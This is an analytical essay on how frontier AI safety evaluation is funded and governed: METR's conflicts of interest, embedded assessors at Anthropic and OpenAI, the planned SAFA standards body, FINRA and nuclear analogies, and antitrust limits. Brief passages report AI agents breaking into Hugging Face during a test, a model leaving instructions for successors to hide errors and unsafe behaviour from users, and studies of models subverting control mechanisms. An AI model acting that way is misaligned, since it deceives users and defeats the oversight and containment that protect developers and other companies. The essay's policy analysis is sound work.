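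METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from work on Anthropic. Some METR staff also came from AI companies, including Joe Benton, who joined from Anthropic in 2026, and Josh Engels, who came from Google DeepMind.

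*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives share the concern. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. METR also points out that it takes no money from developers, and its policy is to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it can't remove.

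AI companies and safety officials defend the movement of staff from developers to evaluators. They argue that the research community has always been small and that former employees know best how to test these models. That is a good reason to hire them, but a weaker reason to let them judge recent colleagues' work. METR could require a waiting period before a new employee works on a former employer's models, though this would leave fewer people available from an already small team. Government institutes such as AISI face the same problem.

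### More money than people

METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees. It published five assessments involving OpenAI or Anthropic between late August and early November 2026, the same period as its second risk exercise. Business Standard reported that Barnes said METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised. Developers compete for the same people and can offer them shares that are rising fast in value.

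If qualified evaluators are scarce, part of any new money will only raise their pay or move them from one organisation to another. Another dollar then buys less testing than in the five-developer example, where every dollar for the shared body bought a dollar's worth. METR's capacity would then be like the crowded club described earlier. Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania told CNBC that the whole field is "not robust enough right now".

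Some tests are expensive even when an evaluator has enough staff. One evaluator told Axios that he would need to buy information about unpublished software vulnerabilities to test models' hacking ability responsibly. A single vulnerability can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so ten could cost as much as $1 million, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One developer dismissed the problem, telling him its model could find new vulnerabilities on its own.

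### Testing that developers get free

When donations fund testing, nobody has to persuade developers to pay, and developers face no financial penalty for refusing. At the 30-cent return in the earlier example, $71 million of shared testing would be worth $21.3 million to each of the five developers, and none of them would have paid anything. METR's independence depends on a rule against accepting developers' money, which makes every developer a financial free-rider.

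The four companies that took part in METR's Frontier Risk Report still accepted some risk of leaks and embarrassment, and METR thanked their employees for the substantial effort they put in. Microsoft, Amazon and xAI avoided that work and risk in that exercise, but they can read the same public report. They can also use METR's published research and Hawk, its open-source software for running tests of AI agents. METR built Hawk on AISI's Inspect, so developers that use it benefit from both American philanthropy and British taxes.

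Donors can justify paying for safety testing because it benefits the public as well as AI companies' shareholders. But each foundation has a reason to wait for others to pay, and the concentration of funding suggests that a few have taken on most of the cost. If one of them stops giving, METR can't replace the money by charging AI companies without abandoning its distinctive policy against doing so.

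METR's record also can't show how much developers would pay for its work, because METR has never charged them. Some of that work is clearly valuable to the developers themselves, including the confidential reports on each company's weaknesses. Anthropic has agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for a team of evaluators, so at least one large developer is willing to pay for outside assessment.

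## Assessors placed inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Accenture's team will be embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer for a period with access to its internal systems. Anthropic and OpenAI made separate agreements with such assessors in the autumn of 2026. Each company picked its own evaluators and negotiated its own terms, so the money and access it provides go towards assessing its own models, whereas a contribution to a pooled body helps everyone.

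### From the Hugging Face attack to the White House accord

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. They initially had two days at OpenAI's offices and ended up with six, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Because there was so much material to read, they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and warned that the agents had significantly worse judgment than human researchers. Six days was evidently too short, which is a practical reason to let assessors stay longer.

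On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development and promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed the idea but cautioned that a handful of entities shouldn't control oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

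Both companies also signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI's owner, SpaceX. The signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

Trump administration officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, CNA reported, citing a White House statement. Each is also to announce, by that date, a process for controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. The companies committed to minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date. A signatory without an auditor on 3 December had four weeks to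 find one, which leaves little time to negotiate deep access and may well lead it to choose a firm it already knows.

### Anthropic's agreements with Accenture and METR

Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on 18 September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes red-teaming models, testing their safeguards and assessing whether they behave as intended. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years.

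Spread evenly, Anthropic's share would be $200 million a year. That is 20 times CAISI's annual budget and more than 16 times the total in the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, to which Anthropic also contributed. The figure is expected spending, and "capacity" may include a lot of hiring and equipment as well as tests. But even if Anthropic spends only a tenth of it, it will put far more into evaluators it chooses than it appears to have put into the common fund. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic was paying Accenture directly because the work was urgent, and that it thought the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources".

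Accenture has other business with Anthropic. The two companies formed a partnership in 2025 under which Accenture would train 30,000 people to use Claude, and Accenture sells a security product that runs on Claude, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*. Earlier in 2026, Accenture forecast that its business with a group of AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI would more than double within a year.

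More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on the day of the announcement asking for "meaningfully independent" embedded evaluators. They said these evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers, a condition Accenture seems not to meet. A month later, Anthropic published its own criteria, which require that an evaluator not depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive the loss of Anthropic's evaluation fees, but a harsh report could also cost it consulting work and product sales.

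Anthropic's agreement with METR is stronger on independence. Since October, six METR employees have had company hardware, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR was to fund their work itself. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The METR employees can't access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may tell readers whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

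These terms followed difficult negotiations. Reuters reported that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly asked developers to allow prompt publication and private interviews with staff.

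METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic gives evaluators at a middle level less information but lets them publish without permission, subject to similar redactions. SecureBio, at the lowest level, reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

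Anthropic compares its plan to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. METR's access resembles that of bank examiners more than its authority does. A bank can't choose or remove its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR and no law requires it to continue the arrangement.

### OpenAI's four pilot projects

OpenAI had used outside testers for years, but under restrictive contracts. The contracts, excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), required evaluators to get the company's written approval before publishing and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI offered to pay all its evaluators, although some declined, and said payment never depended on the results.

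OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo is to send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms developers use to align and control them. OpenAI had already seen similar behaviour while training GPT-5.6 Sol, which left instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

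METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will review OpenAI's internal alignment tests to see how well they detect deception, manipulation and similar faults. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

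The table compares the main agreements at both companies, using what the parties have made public.

| Developer and assessor | Who pays | Duration | Systems and staff open to the assessor | Developer's control over people and information | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Accenture | Anthropic | Contract length not disclosed; investment planned over five years | Access "comparable to an employee's" promised, including conversations with staff | Not disclosed | Can report incidents; other terms not disclosed |
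| Anthropic: METR | METR | Not disclosed | Tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk assessors; staff can share information freely outside the excluded categories | Customer data, privileged material and architecture excluded; any say over METR's staff not disclosed | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| OpenAI: METR | Not disclosed, but METR refuses developers' money | Not disclosed | Saved versions of the model, test results and monitoring records from one training run | Access subject to agreement; details not disclosed | Allowed after OpenAI redacts confidential material; other terms not disclosed |
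| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Not disclosed | Four months | Selected code, training data and models; staff chosen by OpenAI | Can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Two reports; redactions allowed, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI: Transluce | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, including their raw reasoning; selected tests and safety documents; some researchers | Approves Transluce's staff and any extra access | Transluce controls the text; redactions allowed; nothing on internal-only models |
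| OpenAI: Goodfire | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Not disclosed | Will publish some findings; other terms not disclosed |

Transluce has disclosed the most about its terms. It promised in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* to report every request for more access and whether OpenAI granted it. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings. These terms are a clear improvement on the 2025 contracts, under which an evaluator needed OpenAI's approval to publish at all.

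The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limitation, however, because the risks of internal use were a main reason for bringing assessors inside. The public will learn what Transluce thinks of the tests on models already on sale, while the results for newer models stay with OpenAI and its board committee.

Apollo can publish information from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo may tell readers so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement. This right helps readers judge how far to trust a conclusion. OpenAI's promise not to withhold evidence merely because it is unfavourable is harder for outsiders to check. Much of the evidence about a training run is also valuable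 intellectual property, so the company will often have an acceptable reason to keep an embarrassing detail private.

### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Critics say OpenAI has delivered much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

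OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. METR had also asked to study internal incidents. A second METR project, on OpenAI's monitoring systems, still depends on the two agreeing on its scope. The AI commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that none of the four projects would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

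OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was opening the sensitive tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims. These points are reasonable for a first pilot, but they don't explain why Altman promised employee-like access before the company had worked out what it could offer. Anthropic's agreement with METR shows that a developer can offer considerably more.

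GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al.), published in September, provides a more neutral standard than Altman's words. It recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate problems. Transluce has a route for escalation, but a six-week or four-month visit isn't continuous. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow their visit with about eight more weeks in early 2027. The paper also asks developers to cover alignment, the monitoring of internal agents, and those agents' permissions and security controls. OpenAI's projects concentrate on alignment and monitoring. None of the four focuses mainly on permissions and security controls, which directly affect whether agents can get out of a test and attack another company.

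OpenAI had also dismissed three safety employees, all closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, according to thezvi. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the attack. The stated reason was that the three had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. In public, the former employees have focused more on what OpenAI did next. Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he saw auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's pledge, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

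Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were justified without knowing what the three shared and what the company's rules allowed. A developer is entitled to protect confidential information, including from evaluators. But embedded assessors learn a lot from informal conversations. Employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs over an outside collaboration will probably be more careful about what they say, which could weaken an assessment even if OpenAI honours every term of the contract.

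### How separate contracts change free-riding

Separate contracts largely solve the free-riding problem for the assessment itself. In the five-developer example, each dollar spent on the shared body returned 30 cents to every developer, so paying $4 million left a developer $2.8 million worse off. If the developer instead spends the $4 million on an assessment of its own models, also worth $1.50 per dollar in total, it receives $1.10 of that in credibility and early warnings, and each of the other four receives 10 cents. The developer gets back $4.4 million, a gain of $400,000, even if nobody else pays.

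The White House accord strengthens this incentive, because a signatory can't keep its pledge by pointing to another company's auditor. The accord therefore works like one of Olson's selective incentives, though a weak one because it is voluntary. Pressure on particular companies may have had a similar effect. In the week of OpenAI's announcement, California sued the company over what the state's attorney general said were 80 loss-of-control incidents. OpenAI needed evidence about its own models, which a clean report on another developer couldn't provide.

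Developers have less incentive to fund shared methods. If a dollar spent on a better testing method returned 50 cents to each of the five developers, the total return would be $2.50, more than the group gets from an individual assessment. A developer would still choose the assessment, because it returns $1.10 to the developer that pays for it. Each developer would end up $2 million ahead if all five each spent $4 million on their own assessments, and $6 million ahead if they spent it on shared methods instead. The numbers are invented, but they show how embedded assessment could boom while the tests that assessors use remain short of money.

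Developers also have more power over evaluators when each contract is separate. A company that doesn't pay its assessor can still decide whether to invite it back. Transluce has yet to settle the details of its 2027 assessment, METR is waiting for agreement on its second OpenAI project, and SecureBio may win wider rights from Anthropic. All three would like the relationship to continue, so they may be tempted not to contest a redaction. OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that thezvi relays. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which is some evidence of independence, but it may still be harder for an assessor to judge a company that might one day buy it.

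Competition also favours evaluators. Qualified evaluators are scarce, as the Frontier Model Forum has acknowledged, which gives METR in particular some bargaining power. People also now judge OpenAI's terms against Anthropic's. A developer could therefore offer evaluators better terms to avoid looking worse than a rival, even without a pooled body to coordinate the two.

Negotiating each agreement separately is slow, though. Five developers working with the same four evaluators would need 20 contracts. A pooled body could use nine, one with each developer and one with each evaluator. It could also require the same access and publication rules of everyone. OpenAI's four assessors work under different terms, so readers who compare their reports will have to allow for differences in what each team could see.

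### What rivals get from these programmes

Other developers can use some of this work for free. They can read the published reports, including Apollo's account of its methods, and check their own models for the same faults. OpenAI has described its procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, which another company could copy when it brings in assessors. Transluce will document its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and it gives away research tools. METR has published an outline of the questions investigators should answer after an AI system misbehaves and the access they might need.

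Anthropic's spending on Accenture could also help its rivals. The partnership isn't exclusive, and Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Evaluators who learn the job at Anthropic could then do it better elsewhere, so Anthropic's $1 billion would partly pay to train evaluators for its competitors. Anthropic would still benefit from being first, and its secrets should stay confidential.

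The developer under assessment gets much of the benefit. Goodfire's main findings go to OpenAI's researchers, and Transluce's results on internal-only models go to OpenAI and its board committee. Redactions may also remove the details a rival would most need. If Apollo found that a particular training method encouraged models to subvert oversight, another company would want to know whether it used the same method, but OpenAI could ask to keep the method confidential.

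Embedding assessors in one developer can temporarily leave its rivals with less testing than before, because all developers need the same small pool of specialists. METR is already short of researchers, and the six inside Anthropic can't spend the same weeks on Google's or Meta's models. A ban on working inside two developers at once, which the industry has discussed, would keep them from working with rivals for longer. The pool will stay small until Accenture or someone else trains more people.

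## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI and Anthropic each negotiate their own terms with their assessors, but they and Google are planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which could set common rules. They are modelling it on the organisation that regulates American stockbrokers, which brokers have to join and pay for if they want to deal with the public. Nothing reported so far would impose the same requirement on AI developers.

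### What Hassabis proposed

The idea comes from Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), he called on the United States to create a standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), with federal oversight and enough money for large-scale testing.

A model that scored above certain thresholds on the body's benchmarks would count as a frontier model, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were public. Its developer would submit it for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test for hacking ability, biological threats and other severe dangers, and check whether AI agents try to deceive people or get around their safeguards. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories would help with tests related to national security. Weaker models from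 start-ups and universities would be exempt.

Developers would help design the tests at first. Later the body would write its own and keep them hidden, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It would also replace outdated tests, perhaps every three months. These plans address both ways that test questions become less useful in Esposito and Zhang's model.

Hassabis wrote that the funding would have to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry", because the body would need highly skilled staff and a lot of computing power. He didn't give a budget or say how developers would split the cost. He wrote that the board would include independent experts and open-source representatives. He didn't say that independent members would hold a majority, although TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* described the board that way.

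The review would be voluntary at first. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market. That requirement would end most free-riding on access, since no large developer could easily give up its American customers. Hassabis wanted the body running within months, ideally before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

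During the voluntary stage, Hassabis is counting on prestige to attract developers. But under his rules, any developer that builds a capable enough model becomes a "Frontier Lab", so a company could claim the title without submitting its model or paying for the tests.

The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day, though Elon Musk of xAI called it only "a good starting point for discussions". Dario Amodei of Anthropic had argued in June for something stronger, a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models. The companies also had a commercial reason to want predictable rules. TechCentral noted that the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 about a month earlier had shown that Washington could switch off a leading model overnight.

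### What the three companies are planning

On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks had begun before Amodei called for slower AI development on 12 September. Nearly everything else known about SAFA, including its tentative name, comes from unnamed people. On 24 September The Information reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

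Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted a federally supervised body. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. A fuller account in Chinese, 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government got more involved.

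According to the same account, SAFA would support outside tests of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify auditors. It would also work out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up. The decision affects free-riding, because a body that mainly publishes rules has less to withhold from developers that don't pay.

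Possible leaders included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. The group also discussed the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg. Beth Barnes of METR and Paul Christiano were possible scientific advisers. The organisers hadn't approached everyone on the list, so the list is a poor guide to who will get the jobs. Barnes and Christiano would also have conflicts to resolve. SAFA would presumably depend on developers' money, which METR refuses, and Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

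Membership was undecided too. The planners didn't expect the first assessments to cover Meta or many of the developers that release open models, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

SAFA had no confirmed launch as of 4 December 2026. Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). He plans to spend more time on policy, so the project may not lose its best-known advocate. The White House accord's 31 December deadline for hiring auditors is a bigger difficulty, because SAFA will probably start certifying auditors after the largest developers have chosen theirs.

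### How FINRA makes brokers pay

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees and overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of American financial markets. It writes and enforces rules for brokers, monitors trading for manipulation, licenses people who sell securities and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026).

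FINRA sets its fees by formula, based largely on a firm's revenue, its number of licensed staff and its trading, so a firm can't bargain over its share while FINRA is investigating it. Member firms elect some of the board, with seats for small, medium and large firms, but the by-laws require public members to outnumber industry members.

FINRA's enforcement staff can bring a case against a firm or an individual broker. A hearing panel decides the case and can impose a fine, a suspension or expulsion. The losing firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA and must approve most changes to its rules.

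Brokers can't avoid all this by leaving FINRA. The Securities Exchange Act requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one open to ordinary brokers. A firm that loses its membership therefore loses its business. In 2024, a federal appeals court issued a preliminary ruling in Alpine Securities v. FINRA that stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

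Membership was not always compulsory. Congress authorised brokers' associations in 1938, and FINRA's predecessor at first attracted members by letting them give one another trade discounts, while non-members had to pay the same prices as the public. Some brokers still stayed out for decades. From the 1960s the SEC regulated non-members directly, until Congress ended that option in 1983.

In the five-developer example, a developer was $2.8 million better off if it refused to pay its $4 million share. If refusing also meant losing its American customers, that loss would far outweigh the saving. All five would pay, and each would be $2 million better off.

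Secure funding doesn't guarantee good supervision, however. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage without uncovering his fraud, partly because they had no authority over his advisory business. Hassabis's proposal has a similar gap, since it would have models reviewed shortly before public release. Such a review might never have covered the internal test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

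### Which of FINRA's features SAFA would have

Design choices will decide whether a FINRA-style regulator for AI can work, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Several of those choices changed between Hassabis's July essay and the plan The Information described in September.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
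| Money | Compulsory fees, set by formula | Mostly from industry; no formula | Not disclosed |
| Board | Public members outnumber industry members | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Undecided |
| Government supervision | SEC | Federal oversight | None planned |
| Participation | Required by law for nearly all brokers that deal with the public | Voluntary at first, later a condition of entering the US market | Undecided |
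| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | No US deployment without a pass, once the tests are compulsory | Not disclosed |

Like FINRA, SAFA would be a private body that writes rules for an industry, but it would start without the legal powers that make brokers pay and obey. Developers could therefore again benefit without paying. If three of the five developers in the example pay $4 million each, they each lose $400,000 overall, while the two that stay out gain $3.6 million each. The founders must expect some private return to offset that loss. Influence over the rules is an obvious possibility, and it is what worries their competitors.

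Voluntary promises can still have some legal force. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes, in discussing the White House accord, that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against misleading business claims, might punish companies that break public commitments. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that claimed to follow SAFA's standards but didn't. A developer that never joined would have made no such claim, so this enforcement would expose members to a legal risk that outsiders avoid, whereas a selective incentive should make joining more attractive.

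Congress could provide the missing legal compulsion. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills, put forward by early December, that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Two of them rely on independent verification organisations, which are officially recognised outside bodies that check AI systems. SAFA could perhaps apply to become one. But the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills in the next one.

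### Common rules or a cartel

Supporters of an industry body point out that developers know a great deal about how their models fail and can pay for the people and computers that CAISI lacks. An industry body could also move faster than a legislature. Hassabis suggested updating tests every quarter, whereas Hashim and colleagues note that most measures in the SAFE AI Act, the strictest of the three bills, would take 18 months to come into effect. SAFA itself has made slow progress so far, though its organisers lost time waiting for the White House.

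Common rules would also save work. An auditor could qualify once and work for any developer, and readers could compare reports more easily if every assessor had the same access. Small developers would benefit too, since they have the least time to design their own rules.

In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but, The Straits Times reported, questions who writes them, who can take part and whose interests they protect. Gomez competes with the three founders, so he has an interest in weaker rules, but the problem he describes is real.

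Testing has fixed costs, which weigh more heavily on smaller developers. Suppose a review costs a developer $5 million in staff time and delay. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it, while a company with $200 million would spend 2.5%. Basing fees on revenue, as FINRA does, wouldn't remove this burden, because these costs are internal to the developer. Hassabis's exemption for weaker models would protect the smaller company only until its models caught up and it became a serious competitor.

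Developers of open models have more to fear from SAFA. According to 李, some people in the industry worry that these developers will have little part in writing its standards. The standards themselves could also exclude them. Hassabis wants developers to help deal with critical weaknesses discovered after release, which they can't do for copies already downloaded. A strict rule on repairs could therefore effectively ban publishing the weights of the most capable models. Such a ban might be justified for a model that helps people make biological weapons, but companies that sell closed models shouldn't be the only ones to decide.

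An American body may be unable to make Chinese developers take part. Hassabis wants his standards to cover their models but doesn't explain how the body would get access to them before release. DeepSeek or Zhipu could read SAFA's published standards, use whatever was helpful and ignore the rest.

Leaving the rules to government wouldn't necessarily reassure smaller companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that they were unhappy in August that the government was keeping its AI testing framework private. Critics feared that officials were quietly deciding who would get a head start. Small developers may care more about whether the rules are published and outsiders can challenge them than about whether a public or private body writes them.

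Zuckerberg and Huang object to new regulation for different reasons. Zuckerberg argues that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. Huang dismisses warnings of human extinction as unscientific, though he has also said that companies unable to contain their experiments should shut down. Both also have commercial reasons to object, since Meta would face standards written by its rivals, and a slowdown would make Nvidia's chips less urgent to buy. Yet both companies signed the White House accord, so they may object more to a permanent regulator than to an audit.

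Other critics expect SAFA to do too little. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation isn't enough for AI, according to Stan. According to 李, someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum made the more cynical point that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another organisation.

### What antitrust law allows

US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Setting standards together is usually lawful, because common rules often help buyers, and courts weigh those benefits against any harm. A shared test for biological risk or a common form for reporting incidents would probably raise few problems. The same goes for certifying auditors, as long as any competent firm could qualify. Each developer would still have to decide for itself what to charge and when to release its models.

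The legal risk grows when competitors use a standard to keep a rival out. In Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards association's annual meeting with new members, who helped vote down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. The Supreme Court refused to give Allied Tube, one of the steel conduit makers, immunity from an antitrust claim. A standard that ruled out open models could lead to a similar claim if developers of closed models controlled the vote.

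A joint slowdown would be harder to defend under antitrust law. Hassabis wrote that his standards body could coordinate one among the leading developers if the situation became serious enough. Each company would find it easier to slow down if it knew its rivals were doing the same, but customers would wait longer for better products and have no other supplier. A court might strike down such an agreement even if its motive was safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous work. A short pause in response to a specific danger would be easier to justify, but the developers would still take a legal risk.

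Amodei therefore asked for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let frontier developers coordinate on safety standards. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. He warned that this could look like "moat digging", an attempt by frontier companies to protect their position, as Fladgate reported.

Developers may not need a waiver for ordinary testing standards. A 2004 law already limits the damages a standards organisation can face if it is open to all interested parties, balances their interests and allows appeals. A body controlled by three developers would struggle to meet those conditions. The law also doesn't protect the companies that take part. Developers can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance, though a favourable answer wouldn't prevent private lawsuits. A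 waiver would matter most for an agreement to slow down, which Ferguson also has the most reason to be suspicious of.

Giving up federal supervision would leave SAFA more exposed to antitrust claims. Courts have exempted some conduct in the securities industry from antitrust law because the SEC oversees it, but SAFA would have no equivalent protection. It would therefore have trouble copying the methods that once drew brokers into FINRA's predecessor, which could safely limit its discounts to members because Congress had expressly allowed it to. If SAFA barred its certified auditors from working for developers that didn't pay, those developers would have a strong reason to join, but they could also plausibly complain of an illegal boycott.

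## Shared inspection in nuclear power, chemicals and pollution auditing

No law would require developers to join SAFA. American nuclear utilities had no legal duty to join a shared inspection body in 1979 either, but they created one, and every utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to it. Chemical companies started a looser programme a decade later, with disappointing effects on pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists ran a randomised trial to test what would happen if factories no longer chose and paid their own pollution auditors.

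### Nuclear utilities and their shared inspector

Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, the year a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Their premise was that one accident could ruin every nuclear company, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes this shared risk. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan supported the premise by halting an expected revival of nuclear power in the United States and spurring Germany to close its reactors.

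The utilities also have a direct financial stake in one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must help pay, up to a limit. Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of federal nuclear regulators, argues that the utilities set up INPO because Three Mile Island made them realise they were insuring each other.

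Suppose five AI developers had to split a $10 billion bill equally whenever one of them caused a disaster. Inspections that cut one developer's yearly chance of a disaster by a tenth of a percentage point would save each of the others an expected $2 million a year. Each would still prefer that somebody else paid for the inspections, but sharing the bill would increase its return on any money it spent on them. Sharing would also make inspections more necessary, because a careless developer would pay only a fifth of the bill for its own disaster.

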